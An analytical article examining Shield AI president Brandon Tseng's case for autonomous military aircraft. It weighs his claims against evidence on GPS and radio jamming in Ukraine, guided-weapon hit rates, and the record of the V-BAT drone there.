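# Brandon Tseng on Ukraine, electronic warfare and the case for autonomy

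## What does Tseng argue, and how does jamming stop a drone?

Brandon Tseng is an American engineer and former Navy SEAL who co-founded the defence technology company Shield AI in 2015 and is now its president. He argues that military aircraft must be able to navigate and carry out missions on their own, because a capable enemy can cut off the radio signals on which most drones and many guided weapons depend. Since 2024 his main evidence has come from the war in Ukraine, where both sides use electronic warfare heavily. Electronic warfare means using radio signals to block, deceive or locate an enemy's electronic systems, and defending against the same methods.

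Tseng spent seven years in the Navy, about one of them as an officer aboard the USS Pearl Harbor and the rest as a SEAL. He served in Afghanistan, the Pacific and the Persian Gulf. He described that career in The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, an April 2024 interview that the site tagged as sponsored content. He started Shield AI with his brother Ryan and the engineer Andrew Reiter. The company makes Hivemind, software that Tseng calls an "AI pilot", and V-BAT, a long-endurance surveillance and targeting drone that takes off and lands vertically. It acquired V-BAT in 2021 when it bought the drone's maker, Martin UAV.

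Tseng therefore sells what he recommends. Mathews (2026), in *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*, reported that the company was valued at $12.7 billion in March and linked its traction to V-BAT's use in Ukraine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*, reported that by November investors had agreed to a valuation of $28.8 billion, on condition that Shield AI completes its purchase of the radar maker. All of the company's end users so far have been governments, so a government that accepts Tseng's conclusion is a likely customer. This commercial interest is reason enough to seek outside confirmation of what he and the company report about their aircraft.

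### Jamming and spoofing

A typical military drone relies on radio for navigation and communication. A satellite receiver, usually for GPS, works out the drone's position. A data link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and sends video or target data back. Jamming drowns out either signal with stronger noise.

GPS is easier to jam. The receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and computes its position from those times. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground at around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, weaker than the receiver's own background noise. The receiver can detect them only because it searches for a known code, and a jammer can prevent this by adding enough noise.

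A jammer has an advantage because it is close to the receiver. Radio power spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance d, so the power that arrives falls as 1/d². A jammer delivers 100 times as much power from 1 km as from 10 km. Even at 10 km, a one-watt jammer with a clear line of sight puts roughly 2 × 10⁻¹² watts into a simple antenna at the GPS frequency, more than ten thousand times the power of the satellite signal. Hills can obstruct jamming, and some antennas can suppress signals from the jammer's direction, but the jammer starts with a very large advantage in power.

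A jammer disrupts a drone's data link by transmitting noise that overpowers the operator's commands. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, the jammer's advantage at the drone is the square of the ratio of their distances from it. A drone 9 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer receives noise 81 times stronger than its commands. The link therefore gets worse as the drone approaches the enemy, where the operator needs it most. The drone sends video back to the operator, so to block it the enemy has to overpower the signal at the operator's antenna, often from farther away.

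When jamming cuts the link, some drones follow a stored instruction to fly home, but this is of little use if the jamming has also blocked GPS. An FPV drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers through its video feed, usually can't find its target without the link.

Spoofing, unlike jamming, sends the receiver false satellite signals, from which it computes a wrong position. The autopilot may follow these plausible coordinates for a long way, whereas a jammed receiver reports that it has no fix, so the aircraft can switch to another navigation method. In May 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reported Lithuania's account of Moscow steering Ukrainian drones onto allied territory.

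### Navigating without GPS

The oldest electronic substitute is inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. The system doesn't rely on radio signals, so it can't be jammed. But its errors also add up. The computer integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant accelerometer error b produces a position error of about ½bt² after time t.

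An acceleration error of 0.001 g, a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity (about 0.0098 metres per second squared), makes the position wrong by about 18 metres after one minute, which most missions could tolerate. After ten minutes the error is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 km. If the computer's estimate of which way is down is off by roughly a twentieth of a degree, it misreads part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of that size. More expensive instruments drift far more slowly, but they still drift. Tseng says V-BAT flies for 13 hours, so some other sensor has to correct the position estimate during the flight.

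A camera can do this in two ways. Software can track features on the ground from one frame to the next and measure how the aircraft has moved. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because small errors in each step still accumulate. The software can also match the view below against stored satellite images or maps, which gives an actual position and removes the accumulated error. Cloud, open water and fresh snow make matching hard because they leave few recognizable features in view, and matching at night requires an infrared camera.

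Only some details of how Hivemind combines such methods are public. Tseng told The War Zone that the software has three parts, which he called perception, cognition and action. Perception includes "state estimation" (working out the aircraft's own position and motion), mapping, and recognising objects such as a door or a missile launcher. Cognition plans the mission for one aircraft or a team, and action covers the flight controls. All of the software runs on a computer aboard the aircraft. In a June funding announcement, Shield AI (2022) said that Hivemind uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to discover tactics. Fortune (2025) lists infrared cameras, radar, signals intelligence and satellites among Hivemind's inputs.

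Most self-driving machines share this general design. Tseng gave The War Zone no figure for accuracy or drift, and did not explain what corrects V-BAT's position estimate over the sea, although he named maritime surveillance as the first job for a V-BAT team. The omission matters particularly for a targeting drone, because if its position estimate is off by 500 metres, the coordinates it reports for a missile launcher will be off by about as much, unless something else in the picture gives the true location.

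### Three kinds of autonomy

Cameras and accelerometers replace GPS. They do nothing for the data link, and an aircraft that can find its way may still need a person to tell it what to do when it arrives. So it helps to separate three abilities that people often run together under the word autonomy:

- navigating alone, which means reaching a place and returning without GPS or a pilot;
- carrying out a mission alone, for example searching an area, choosing where to look next and keeping away from air defences;
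- choosing to use force, which means deciding to attack a particular target without a person's decision.

Tseng's AI pilot is meant to navigate and carry out the mission, but he holds that people should decide whether to use lethal force. Evidence that a drone has one ability is weak evidence that it has another. For example, a drone that can fly home by camera may not be able to search for a radar unaided. A surveillance drone that finds the radar must still report it, either over a link that works at least briefly or by bringing the recording back.

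These abilities are not new. In his written statement, *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, Tseng (2023) pointed to an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, fielded in the 1980s, that could search for and engage Soviet vessels. He called it arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The advantage he claims for Hivemind is flexibility, meaning that the software can run many kinds of mission on many kinds of aircraft.

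### The argument in steps

Tseng made the case for autonomy at length to the House Armed Services Committee in September 2024. His reasoning follows step by step, with later remarks included where they make it more precise.

1. Capable enemies jam GPS and communications. Tseng (2024), in *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee*, named Russia, China and Iran.
2. Drones and weapons that need either signal then fail. In May 2026 he said this of "the vast majority, if not 99%" of US military systems, as Taylor (2026), in *Shield AI president*, reported.
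3. An aircraft with an AI pilot keeps working. Tseng's proof is V-BAT, which he told the committee had completed a deep targeting mission for Ukraine under jamming.
4. Onboard autonomy is therefore necessary, and deserves funding to match. Tseng ranks it above stealth technology and GPS satellites in importance.

Anyone with access to the battlefield or a test range can check the first two steps. The 99% figure is the weakest part. Tseng gave Taylor no count to support it, and the article's headline applies it to autonomous systems, while his own words cover military systems in general, a far larger group that includes plenty of equipment that doesn't need GPS.

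The last step, that an AI pilot is necessary, is harder to defend. V-BAT working under jamming would show that an AI pilot is one solution. It is necessary only if every other solution fails, and Tseng's House statement does not go through the others. Dan Gwak, a Shield AI investor and board member, supplied the missing premise in an October 2024 Wall Street Journal article that Hood Tech Vision reposted. He asked how a plane will fly if a pilot cannot sit in it and nobody can control it remotely, and replied, "There's only one answer, and that's AI." His reasoning holds if remote control is impossible. If jamming only makes remote control harder, or cannot reach some kind of control link, there is more than one answer. The third step also leaves the cause uncertain, since a drone may survive jamming because of a better antenna or radio as well as its software.

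Tseng also makes two arguments for autonomy that do not depend on jamming. The first is that surface-to-air missiles have made some airspace too dangerous for crewed aircraft. The second is that there will never be enough human pilots for the millions of drones he expects armies to field. He told the House committee that with AI pilots, one person could soon command thousands of drones.

Tseng bases his case for funding on the comparison with stealth and GPS. He argues that a budget officer can see stealth aircraft and satellites, but the Pentagon thinks of software as nearly free. He asked the Senate forum to give autonomy software its own place in a programme's budget from the start, as an engine has. He proposed to the House committee that, within three years, a quarter of the Pentagon's spending on research, operations and acquisition should go through a new system in which the military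 describes a problem and companies propose solutions. He also backed Section 833 of that year's House defence bill, which would favour separate competitions for an aircraft and its autonomy software. Shield AI would gain directly from this, because Tseng wants Hivemind to fly on every manufacturer's jets.

One of his recommendations would be useful whoever wins the contracts. He urged that major units run at least two full practice missions under GPS and communications jamming before they deploy, with a report within 30 days on how well their weapons and surveillance systems survived. Such reports would provide data on the second step of his argument. By August 2026, in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft* (Tseng, 2026), he wanted Taiwan and the United States to test every weapon they buy against such jamming or require a battlefield record in Ukraine, which Shield AI advertises that it has.

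### How the argument changed

Tseng traces the idea to well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025), an interview published by Booz Allen, a business partner of Shield AI, he recalls wanting a small drone that could enter a building ahead of soldiers, but drones lose GPS and their radio link indoors. A Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18s told him that jamming in Syria was doing the same to large American drones and grounding them. The company's first product, the Nova quadcopter, flew inside buildings, and according to Shield AI it had carried Hivemind in combat since 2018. The story is plausible and fits the order in which the company's products appeared, though Tseng told it a decade later.

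Before the invasion, Tseng based his public case on China. In *Shield AI co-founder*, Tseng (2021) compared the Chinese military to Tesla and the American one to General Motors, and wanted to move money away from aircraft carriers, tanks and helicopters. His earliest statement found on both jamming and Ukraine is in the funding announcement of June 2022. He said that Russia and China were jamming GPS and communications, so the United States and its allies needed swarms flown by AI pilots. He added that if such swarms had been on Ukraine's border, Russia "may have thought twice about invading". Hivemind was not yet on V-BAT at the time, but Shield AI promised it would be "soon".

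Tseng did not return to this theme consistently at first. When Shield AI (2022) extended the same funding round that December, he spoke of deterrence and did not mention Ukraine. In October 2023 he told Breaking Defense (2023) that customers had begun to ask for aircraft that work without GPS or communications, and that his company had been working on them for eight years. His Senate statement two months later is about China and does not mention Ukraine. In it, he did claim that Shield AI was the only company in the world to have deployed aircraft that could carry out a mission without GPS, communications or a remote pilot.

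In 2024 the war in Ukraine became central to Tseng's argument. In May he cited reports that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month and told Struta (2024) that at some point "every single asset" would need AI to power, command and manoeuvre it. His team first took V-BAT to Ukraine for jamming tests in June, according to GovExec (2024), and by September he could tell Congress about a mission instead of a forecast. A year later he told Booz Allen that Ukraine was what "really changed the conversation".

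It also changed the product. In August 2026 Tseng said that Ukraine had forced Shield AI "to design for zero dependency on connectivity as a hard requirement". That is hard to reconcile with the boast of 2023, unless the boast was mainly about Nova. Flying through a house without GPS for a few minutes is a different problem from crossing a front line and circling for hours, and by Tseng's account the company had more to learn about the second.

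Tseng's claims about deterrence have grown firmer over the same years. In 2022 he said Russia "may have thought twice". In *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Masters of Scale, he promised that Putin would not have invaded if Ukraine had put up hundreds of thousands of drones a week beforehand, a claim no evidence could settle.

Tseng has pushed back his timeline. His founding idea in 2015 was that AI should pilot and command every military asset by 2035, and he repeated it to The War Zone in April 2024. He now expects autonomous systems to become ubiquitous in defence between 2040 and 2045. He blames slow procurement and reluctant investors for the delay and has not lowered his expectations of the technology; he told Taylor that swarms of 20 to 100 AI-piloted craft would be normal in battle within five years. But the later date is hard to reconcile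 with calling autonomy "necessary". If most military systems lack onboard autonomy for another fifteen years or so, the forces using them will have to get through jamming by other means.

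## What did jamming do to drones and guided weapons in Ukraine?

Tseng made his broadest claims about failed equipment at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in Santa Clara, California, on 16 September 2024. The chairman, Mike Rogers, asked what he had learned in Ukraine. According to the official transcript, *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (House Armed Services Committee, 2026), Tseng replied that Ukrainians refuse to use anything that doesn't work in battle, and that "the amount of U.S. equipment that they do not use is staggering". He meant everything from the most advanced weapons to cheap drones. Rogers asked for an example.

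Tseng chose HIMARS, an American rocket launcher he had used in Afghanistan. He said its laser-guided rounds work without GPS, but rounds that rely mainly on GPS rarely hit. When another member asked whether he had just called HIMARS a bad weapon, Tseng said he meant only the GPS-guided rounds, which he said had a very low success rate. Representative Matt Gaetz asked what all the unused equipment was worth, and Tseng answered, "It is in the billions." He gave no source, and the committee's record lists no document or later answer that supplies one. When asked whether Ukraine had requested the equipment or the United States had simply sent it, he said it was probably both.

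Most of the public evidence is about how often weapons hit, and little of it covers what sits unused in Ukrainian depots. That makes it possible to check what Tseng said about GPS, but his figure in the billions remains his own estimate.

### Shells, bombs and rockets

Four months before the hearing, The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command had written between autumn 2023 and April 2024. The hit rate fell most for Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate dropped below 10% over the next several months. The Ukrainian analysts blamed Russian jamming. Ukrainian officials said the United States then stopped sending the shells.

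Nine years earlier, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had rated the then-new version of Excalibur effective and 97% reliable, with an accuracy of better than 10 metres. A reliability score measures the share of shells that function as designed, not the share that hit a target despite jamming.

The Ukrainian figures also have weaknesses. They rely on what observers saw. Gunners fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period, and many of those landed unobserved. Crews had already come to dislike Excalibur because each shot needed slow calculations and programming. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less accurate, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Jamming is the most likely cause of Excalibur's collapse, but it may not be the only one.

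The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks bombs fitted with it were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 km. The manufacturer sent an improved version that May. Russia stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its low in July, but it stayed above 60% for much of the year.

Losing GPS could explain an early miss of 20 metres but hardly one of 1.2 km. A JDAM that loses GPS falls back on its inertial sensors, and *Jamming JDAM*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, gives the expected accuracy as 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres without. Ukraine's version glides for up to 80 km, which gives inertial errors more time to grow, and a wrong position at release or a spoofed signal could have added to the errors.

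The GBU-39, a small glide bomb, is the best counterexample to Tseng's claim. It also navigates by GPS and inertial sensors, and nearly 90% of those dropped by Ukrainian aircraft hit their targets. Ukrainian officials said that a ground-launched version did badly. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that an adapted weapon, which outside experts took to be the ground-launched version, had failed for several reasons, including jamming. His remark that people fighting for their lives will try a weapon three times "and then they just throw it aside" supports Tseng's description of Ukrainians as unforgiving customers.

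The Ukrainian assessments did not cover the rockets Tseng cited, so there is no measured hit rate for them. One official told the Post that HIMARS became "completely ineffective" in the war's second year, while others still considered the rockets effective, though jamming could push them 15 metres or more off target. A rocket that misses by that much may still wreck an ammunition dump, but it leaves a pontoon bridge standing. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a later RUSI finding that electronic warfare is especially important against these rockets near the front, and that Ukraine also struggles to get accurate target coordinates.

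Tseng's laser-guided rounds are harder to identify. In January 2024, Ukraine's command wanted a rocket that jamming could not affect and asked for the M26, an old unguided type that scatters small bombs over a wide area. If the army had had a working laser-guided rocket, it would have had much less reason to ask for the M26.

So a "very low" success rate fits Excalibur in late 2023, but not the upgraded JDAM or the air-dropped GBU-39. The evidence for HIMARS rockets is mixed. Some GPS-guided weapons became effective again after engineers modified them, although Ukrainian officials expected any that still worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

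### What brings drones down

At the same hearing Mark Valentine, who runs the government business of the American drone maker Skydio, said Ukraine was losing about 10,000 small surveillance drones a month. Tseng had cited the same number in May for Ukraine's drone losses. Valentine estimated that the entire Pentagon owned about 5,000. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* had reported the same loss estimate from RUSI in 2023. RUSI described a major Russian electronic warfare system roughly every 10 km along the front, but also air defences that had become much more effective, so the monthly total can't be treated as the number of drones lost to jamming.

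*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) breaks down the results of one FPV team's sorties during six months in the Donbas. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served there as a volunteer in 2024 and 2025. His team's drones hit the intended target and exploded in 43% of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukraine's own jammers, switched on without warning, accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. In about 10%, the drone reached its target but the warhead did not explode. That leaves roughly a tenth for flat batteries, crashes into trees and misses.

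Enemy jamming caused 31 of the 57 failures. In every case it broke the data link, because the drones had no GPS receiver to jam. The figure could have been lower, since commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jamming was almost certain. It also excludes missions that the team refused because of jamming, weather or technical faults. Including those lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%. A quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off.

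Based on the same numbers, jamming raised the cost of a hit by roughly 45%. A sortie cost about $500 in materials, so at a 43% success rate each hit cost about $1,160. If the jammed drones had done as well as the others, 43 out of 69 would have hit, or 62%, and each hit would have cost about $800. The 45% is an average. When a jammer was on nearby, flying was "effectively impossible", though an army with enough drones can wait or try somewhere else.

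This helps explain how drones can fail so often and still dominate the fighting. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent attributed around 80% of battlefield casualties to small explosive drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) cited Ukrainian estimates that FPV and other drones contribute to as many as 80% of the Russian targets hit. Jajcay warns that such figures overstate the FPV drone's effect, since most of his team's targets had already been struck by a mortar or by a bomb from another drone. Even so, the figures contradict any reading of Tseng's argument in which jamming has driven remotely piloted drones from the battlefield.

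### American drones

The Wall Street Journal's report of 10 April 2024 supports Tseng's remark about cheap drones, though its sources blamed price and poor construction as well as jamming. According to Fornusek's summary in *WSJ*, company executives, Ukrainian officials and former American defence officials described small drones from American start-ups as expensive, glitchy and hard to repair, and said that Russian electronic warfare sent them off course. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that "every class of U.S. drone" had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than other systems. Some American drones had been useful for scouting, search and rescue, and war crimes investigations. ITC.ua, covering the same report, listed both fragility and the failure to overcome jamming.

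AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade attack drone, objected within two days. The company said in *Switchblade’s Success in Ukraine* (2024) that thousands of its aircraft were working in Ukraine under the most demanding electronic warfare. It cited user feedback but gave no hit rates. Jajcay, who had no commercial interest, also judged drones of the Switchblade type more resistant to interference than FPV drones. Valentine admitted to the committee that Skydio's first drones in Ukraine had performed badly because of their radio, and said that his engineers rewrote its software within days.

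Law in Action's *The Drone Experiment of Ukraine* quotes the Journal's March 2025 finding that Ukrainian drones, often at a tenth of the American price, had proved they could work when jamming blocked radio and satellite signals. So the failures of American start-ups reflect where and how those companies developed their drones as much as the limits jamming imposes. Tseng considers his company an exception. A week after the hearing, he told MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon*, that Shield AI's drones had done better than others because they don't need GPS. He would not say how many he had sent, and the company's V-BAT had also failed at first.

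### Jamming and air defence since 2024

Jamming still stops many aircraft on both sides. According to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported in late 2024 that Ukrainian electronic warfare was keeping a sharply higher share of Russian long-range drones and decoys from reaching their targets.

Air defence is a bigger obstacle than jamming for Ukraine's long-range attacks. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reported RUSI's estimate that Ukraine must launch 100 to 150 drones, costing up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through. At the top price, that is about $800,000 to $1.2 million for every drone that arrives. Ukrainian officials told the Post that jamming has less effect on Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, because it also compares the ground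 below with a stored map, but Russian air defences still shot some down.

Nearer the front, drones face both threats at once. The RUSI analyst Justin Bronk, in a paper covered by Forces News, lists jammers, modified infantry weapons and short-range missiles among Russia's defences against drones. He says Russian forces also hunt drone operators in their hiding places. Autonomous drones might reduce that danger by letting their crews stay farther back. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that air defences and electronic warfare had for three years kept both armies from using aircraft or drones to attack supply lines behind the front. By then Russia had adapted its small drones well enough to begin such attacks.

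### The Predators

Tseng often moves from jamming to the drones that enemies shoot down. In his 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, he said that V-BAT works under jamming, then turned to the Predator and the larger Reaper, the remotely piloted drones he relied on as a SEAL. He said that since October 2023 the Houthis in Yemen had shot down 26 of them and Iran had shot down 14. He put the price at about $40 million per drone, or $1.6 billion for all 40, against about $1 million for the weapon that destroys one. By August he had raised the total to "roughly 50", many of them lost to cheap, mobile weapons.

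These figures come from Tseng, who is describing losses to missiles. They are good evidence that it makes little financial sense to risk a slow $40 million aircraft against a $1 million weapon, and V-BAT, at about $1 million, would be far cheaper to lose. They don't show that the Predators needed onboard autonomy, because a missile can hit a drone whose GPS and data link are working perfectly, and can also hit one with an AI pilot unless the software keeps the aircraft out of range. The losses support buying cheaper drones in larger numbers, whether people or software fly them.

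### Testing before the war

Because of the failures in Ukraine, Tseng wants troops to train, and governments to test weapons, under real jamming. In his oral testimony, he said he had been around American exercises whose organisers promised to jam GPS and communications and then called it off, "because too many of our things we know are going to fail". He said he could probably count on one hand the realistic electronic warfare exercises that troops go through before deployment. Former teammates had told him that they were still training as they had for Iraq and Afghanistan.

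He named no exercise, unit or date, and nobody from the Pentagon was there to answer, since all five witnesses came from industry. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said he had not thought of the training problem before and wanted the readiness subcommittee to examine it seriously. The nearest thing to an official defence had appeared in the Post that May. A senior American defence official said the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided weapons and that fixes sometimes reached Ukraine within hours or days, but gave no examples.

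Later events support Tseng's point about the shortage of realistic tests. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, took five companies to a range in Alaska and tried to jam their drones and radios for four days. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. The drones struggled at first to hold targets and follow routes, partly because of jamming and partly because the technology was immature. The unit has since set up a group to find more places for such trials.

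Albon also reports, as Tseng does not, that interfering with GPS or radio signals in the United States requires approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator. Organizers may have dropped jamming from some exercises because they lacked permission, which would be less damning than fear of embarrassment and would call for a different remedy.

Tseng's proposal to accept a Ukrainian battlefield record in place of a jamming test is also flawed, because such a record quickly goes out of date. Richard Jenkins, head of the sea-drone company Saildrone, told the same hearing that his contacts in Ukraine say a new solution lasts about six weeks before the enemy counters it. A buyer who asked for a battlefield record in early 2023 would have found Excalibur hitting more than half its targets.

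## What happened when V-BAT went to Ukraine?

Shield AI first sent V-BATs to Ukraine early in the full-scale war, and jamming defeated them. Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, gave the reason in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025): the aircraft did not have Hivemind on board, and without it they could not cope with the loss of GPS or their radio link. His engineers then spent about eight months putting Hivemind on V-BAT.

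The company's leaders have since given rough dates. In CSIS's *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of a think-tank event in Washington, Ryan Tseng, Brandon's brother and then the company's co-president, said the first aircraft went "right at the outset of the conflict". The company suspected that the aircraft lacked some of the right capabilities but wasn't sure. *First defeat, then half a billion losses for Russia*, an April 2026 interview with a Polish defence site, Graf, puts the failure in 2022 and 2023 and adds that the British had bought some of the aircraft. The speaker is probably Brandon Tseng, whom the introduction names. The first answer carries the name of the chief executive, Gary Steele, but the speaker later says "I started this company", and Steele did not start it.

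The redesign is harder to date. Mathews places all eight months of it in 2024, but the new V-BAT was already flying against jammers that June. If the work ended then, it began in October 2023; if it ended with the first combat mission in August, it began in December. So when Tseng spoke to Breaking Defense in October 2023 of eight years' work on the problem, the V-BAT he was selling had already failed in Ukraine because it lacked Hivemind, and engineers had at best just begun to install it. A customer who thought his remark described V-BAT would have been misled.

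### The June trial

Shield AI returned to Ukraine in June 2024 to test V-BAT at a range west of Kyiv. Over two days, the Ukrainians ran seven jammers at full power to try to bring it down, but it kept flying. This is one of the better-supported parts of the record. The Wall Street Journal article that Hood Tech Vision reposted attributes the result to the Ukrainian testers and a Ukrainian military document. Defense One obtained a Ukrainian military report from the same month. According to *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW*, the report found that V-BAT could work under heavy jamming in ways that other drones could not.

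Tseng told Defense One that V-BAT flew within 1,000 metres of the jammers with "no impact to our aircraft". He is the only source for that distance, the closest reported. Once an aircraft has stopped using GPS, its distance from a jammer matters mainly for the radio link, and Tseng did not say whether the operators kept their link. The published accounts also omit how far V-BAT's estimate of its own position had drifted by the end of each flight, the figure an artillery officer would most want.

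According to Tseng, the result did not persuade sceptics from NATO and the United States, who replied that all drones failed in Ukraine and that his would too. They wanted to see it work against the Russians.

### The flight in the wrong direction

The first attempt to show them, in August, went badly. Ryan Tseng has told the story at CSIS and at an Air & Space Forces Association panel transcribed in its *Drones in Ukraine* (2025). Shield AI had understood that V-BAT would have GPS on the ground but lose it at about 200 feet (60 metres), where Ukraine's own jammers would reach it. The engineers therefore programmed it to take off with GPS and switch to another navigation method at that height.

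V-BAT lost GPS two or three feet off the ground. It turned the wrong way and flew for about an hour while Ukrainians and Shield AI staff chased it across country with a laptop. They found it circling 60 km away and landed it in a field of sunflowers. The team called the Dallas office, and staff there changed the software within 24 hours so that no part of the flight needed GPS. The next flight, a day later, established V-BAT's reputation.

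Ryan Tseng tells this as a story about fast software work, and repairing flight software in one day is impressive when, as he says, some American programmes take most of a year. Yet the aircraft had got through two days of seven jammers in the June trial while needing GPS for its first 200 feet, so it presumably had a GPS fix whenever it took off. For GPS, the company seems to have fully adopted Brandon Tseng's "hard requirement" of independence from connectivity only after losing sight of its aircraft.

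### The August mission

Ukrainian special operators near Dnipro were having trouble with their own reconnaissance drones, which Russian jamming had made useless. They sent V-BAT across the front to look for air defences, and it found a Buk, a mobile Russian surface-to-air missile system that NATO calls the SA-11. The Ukrainians then fired on it with HIMARS. A company representative gave a similar account to the defence publisher Janes, where it appears in Rozouvan (2025), in *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024*. The published versions differ in their details:

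| Account | Flight | Target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense One | From 40 km behind the front to 100 km beyond it | SA-11 missiles on "11 Buks" | Brandon Tseng |
| Hood Tech Vision (the Journal) | More than 60 miles | One missile system | Brandon Tseng for the strike |
| Rozouvan | Target about 100 km behind the front | Several Buk-M1 systems | Company representative |
| AFA | Six hours | One SA-11 | Ryan Tseng |
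| Mathews | 60 miles | One missile system | Ukrainian documents |

Most of these versions can describe the same flight. Sixty miles is 97 km, which matches the distance flown beyond the front but excludes the 40 km before it. The Journal gives V-BAT a range of 600 miles or 12 hours, or about 80 km/h. At that speed the 280 km round trip takes three and a half hours, so a six-hour flight leaves two and a half hours for searching. One Buk system consists of several vehicles, which may explain why some versions mention one target and others several. The figure of 11 Buks appears nowhere else and is probably a mistake for SA-11.

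It is less clear which rocket the Ukrainians used. The guided rockets that HIMARS usually fires reach about 80 km, too short for a target 100 km behind the front. The Ukrainians may have used ATACMS, a longer-range missile that the same launcher can fire, or the Buk may have been closer than the farthest point of the flight. Tseng said they used "airburst rounds", which scatter fragments over a wide area and can wreck a radar or a missile vehicle without a direct hit. That would help explain why the strike succeeded if, as he told Congress a few weeks later, HIMARS rounds that rely on GPS rarely hit.

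The best confirmation comes from Mathews, who reviewed Ukrainian documents that rated both the jamming trial and the mission successful. She doesn't say whether they recorded a destroyed Buk. The Journal attributes its account of the strike to Tseng. Defense One wrote that a Ukrainian operator had backed his account in the Journal, but the pilot the Journal quoted, call sign Kord, spoke only about the aircraft. "It feels like a good drone for battle," he said, adding that many drones don't pass the test. No account gives a date or place exact enough for an outsider to match the strike to a known Russian loss.

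Defense One also says that Tseng witnessed the operation first-hand. He was in Ukraine around that time, but MacColl describes him in an Uber in Kyiv, eager for more action and on his way to sell drones to military officials. She reports that his employees had been to much more dangerous places. Perhaps he watched the flight on a screen. The same Defense One article dates his testimony to Congress to August, but the hearing took place on 16 September, so the article's incidental details need some caution.

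If the documents are right, the mission establishes that V-BAT could produce target coordinates deep in Russian-held territory without GPS. Ryan Tseng said this "blew the minds" of the Ukrainians. Asked at CSIS how it is possible to navigate without GPS, he listed cameras, thermal cameras, cameras that track the stars, radio signals, inertial sensors and magnetometers. He said a camera pointed at the ground works in only one of about eight main conditions. He was describing what people in the field use and did not say which of these sensors V-BAT carries.

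### From a trial to regular flights

In January 2025 Shield AI announced that it had opened an office in Kyiv and begun training the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of Ukraine's military that operates drones and other robots. The company also mentioned flights over the Black Sea in the announcement, which Defense and Munitions carried. A company representative told Rozouvan in February that the branch had been "operating V-BATs as of January". Shield AI had described preparing crews for the front in its January announcement, so those first flights were probably for training.

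By April the company had engineers and mission staff in Kyiv, had hired Ukrainian veterans and was about to send Ukrainian operators to Texas for advanced training. Shield AI (2025) said in a press release that the Unmanned Systems Forces considered V-BAT decisively better than other drones in the region, but the release did not name any Ukrainian officer.

That month, two Shahed drones hit a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. Nobody was hurt. James Lythgoe, a former Royal Marine who runs the company's Ukrainian operations, had moved the staff because he worried about the attention V-BAT was attracting. He told Mathews he had been advised that the Russians were "very aware of a new capability on the battlefield". Mathews saw a photograph and video of the wrecked building, so the company's word is not the only evidence of the strike. It is a reasonable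 guess that the Russians were aiming at Shield AI.

The most fully described V-BAT mission after the Buk mission also took place in April 2025. Over two days, V-BAT flew some 80 km into Russian-held territory south of Zaporizhzhia, found two military headquarters and barracks from which Russian crews were flying FPV drones, and helped the Ukrainians destroy them. If the account is accurate, V-BAT helped hit crews who were too deep in Russian-held territory for Ukrainian FPV teams to reach. Mathews names no source for the story, so it probably came from the company.

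In late August 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence named Shield AI a "verified business partner", which allows it to compete for state contracts. This status applies to the company and is not an assessment of V-BAT's performance.

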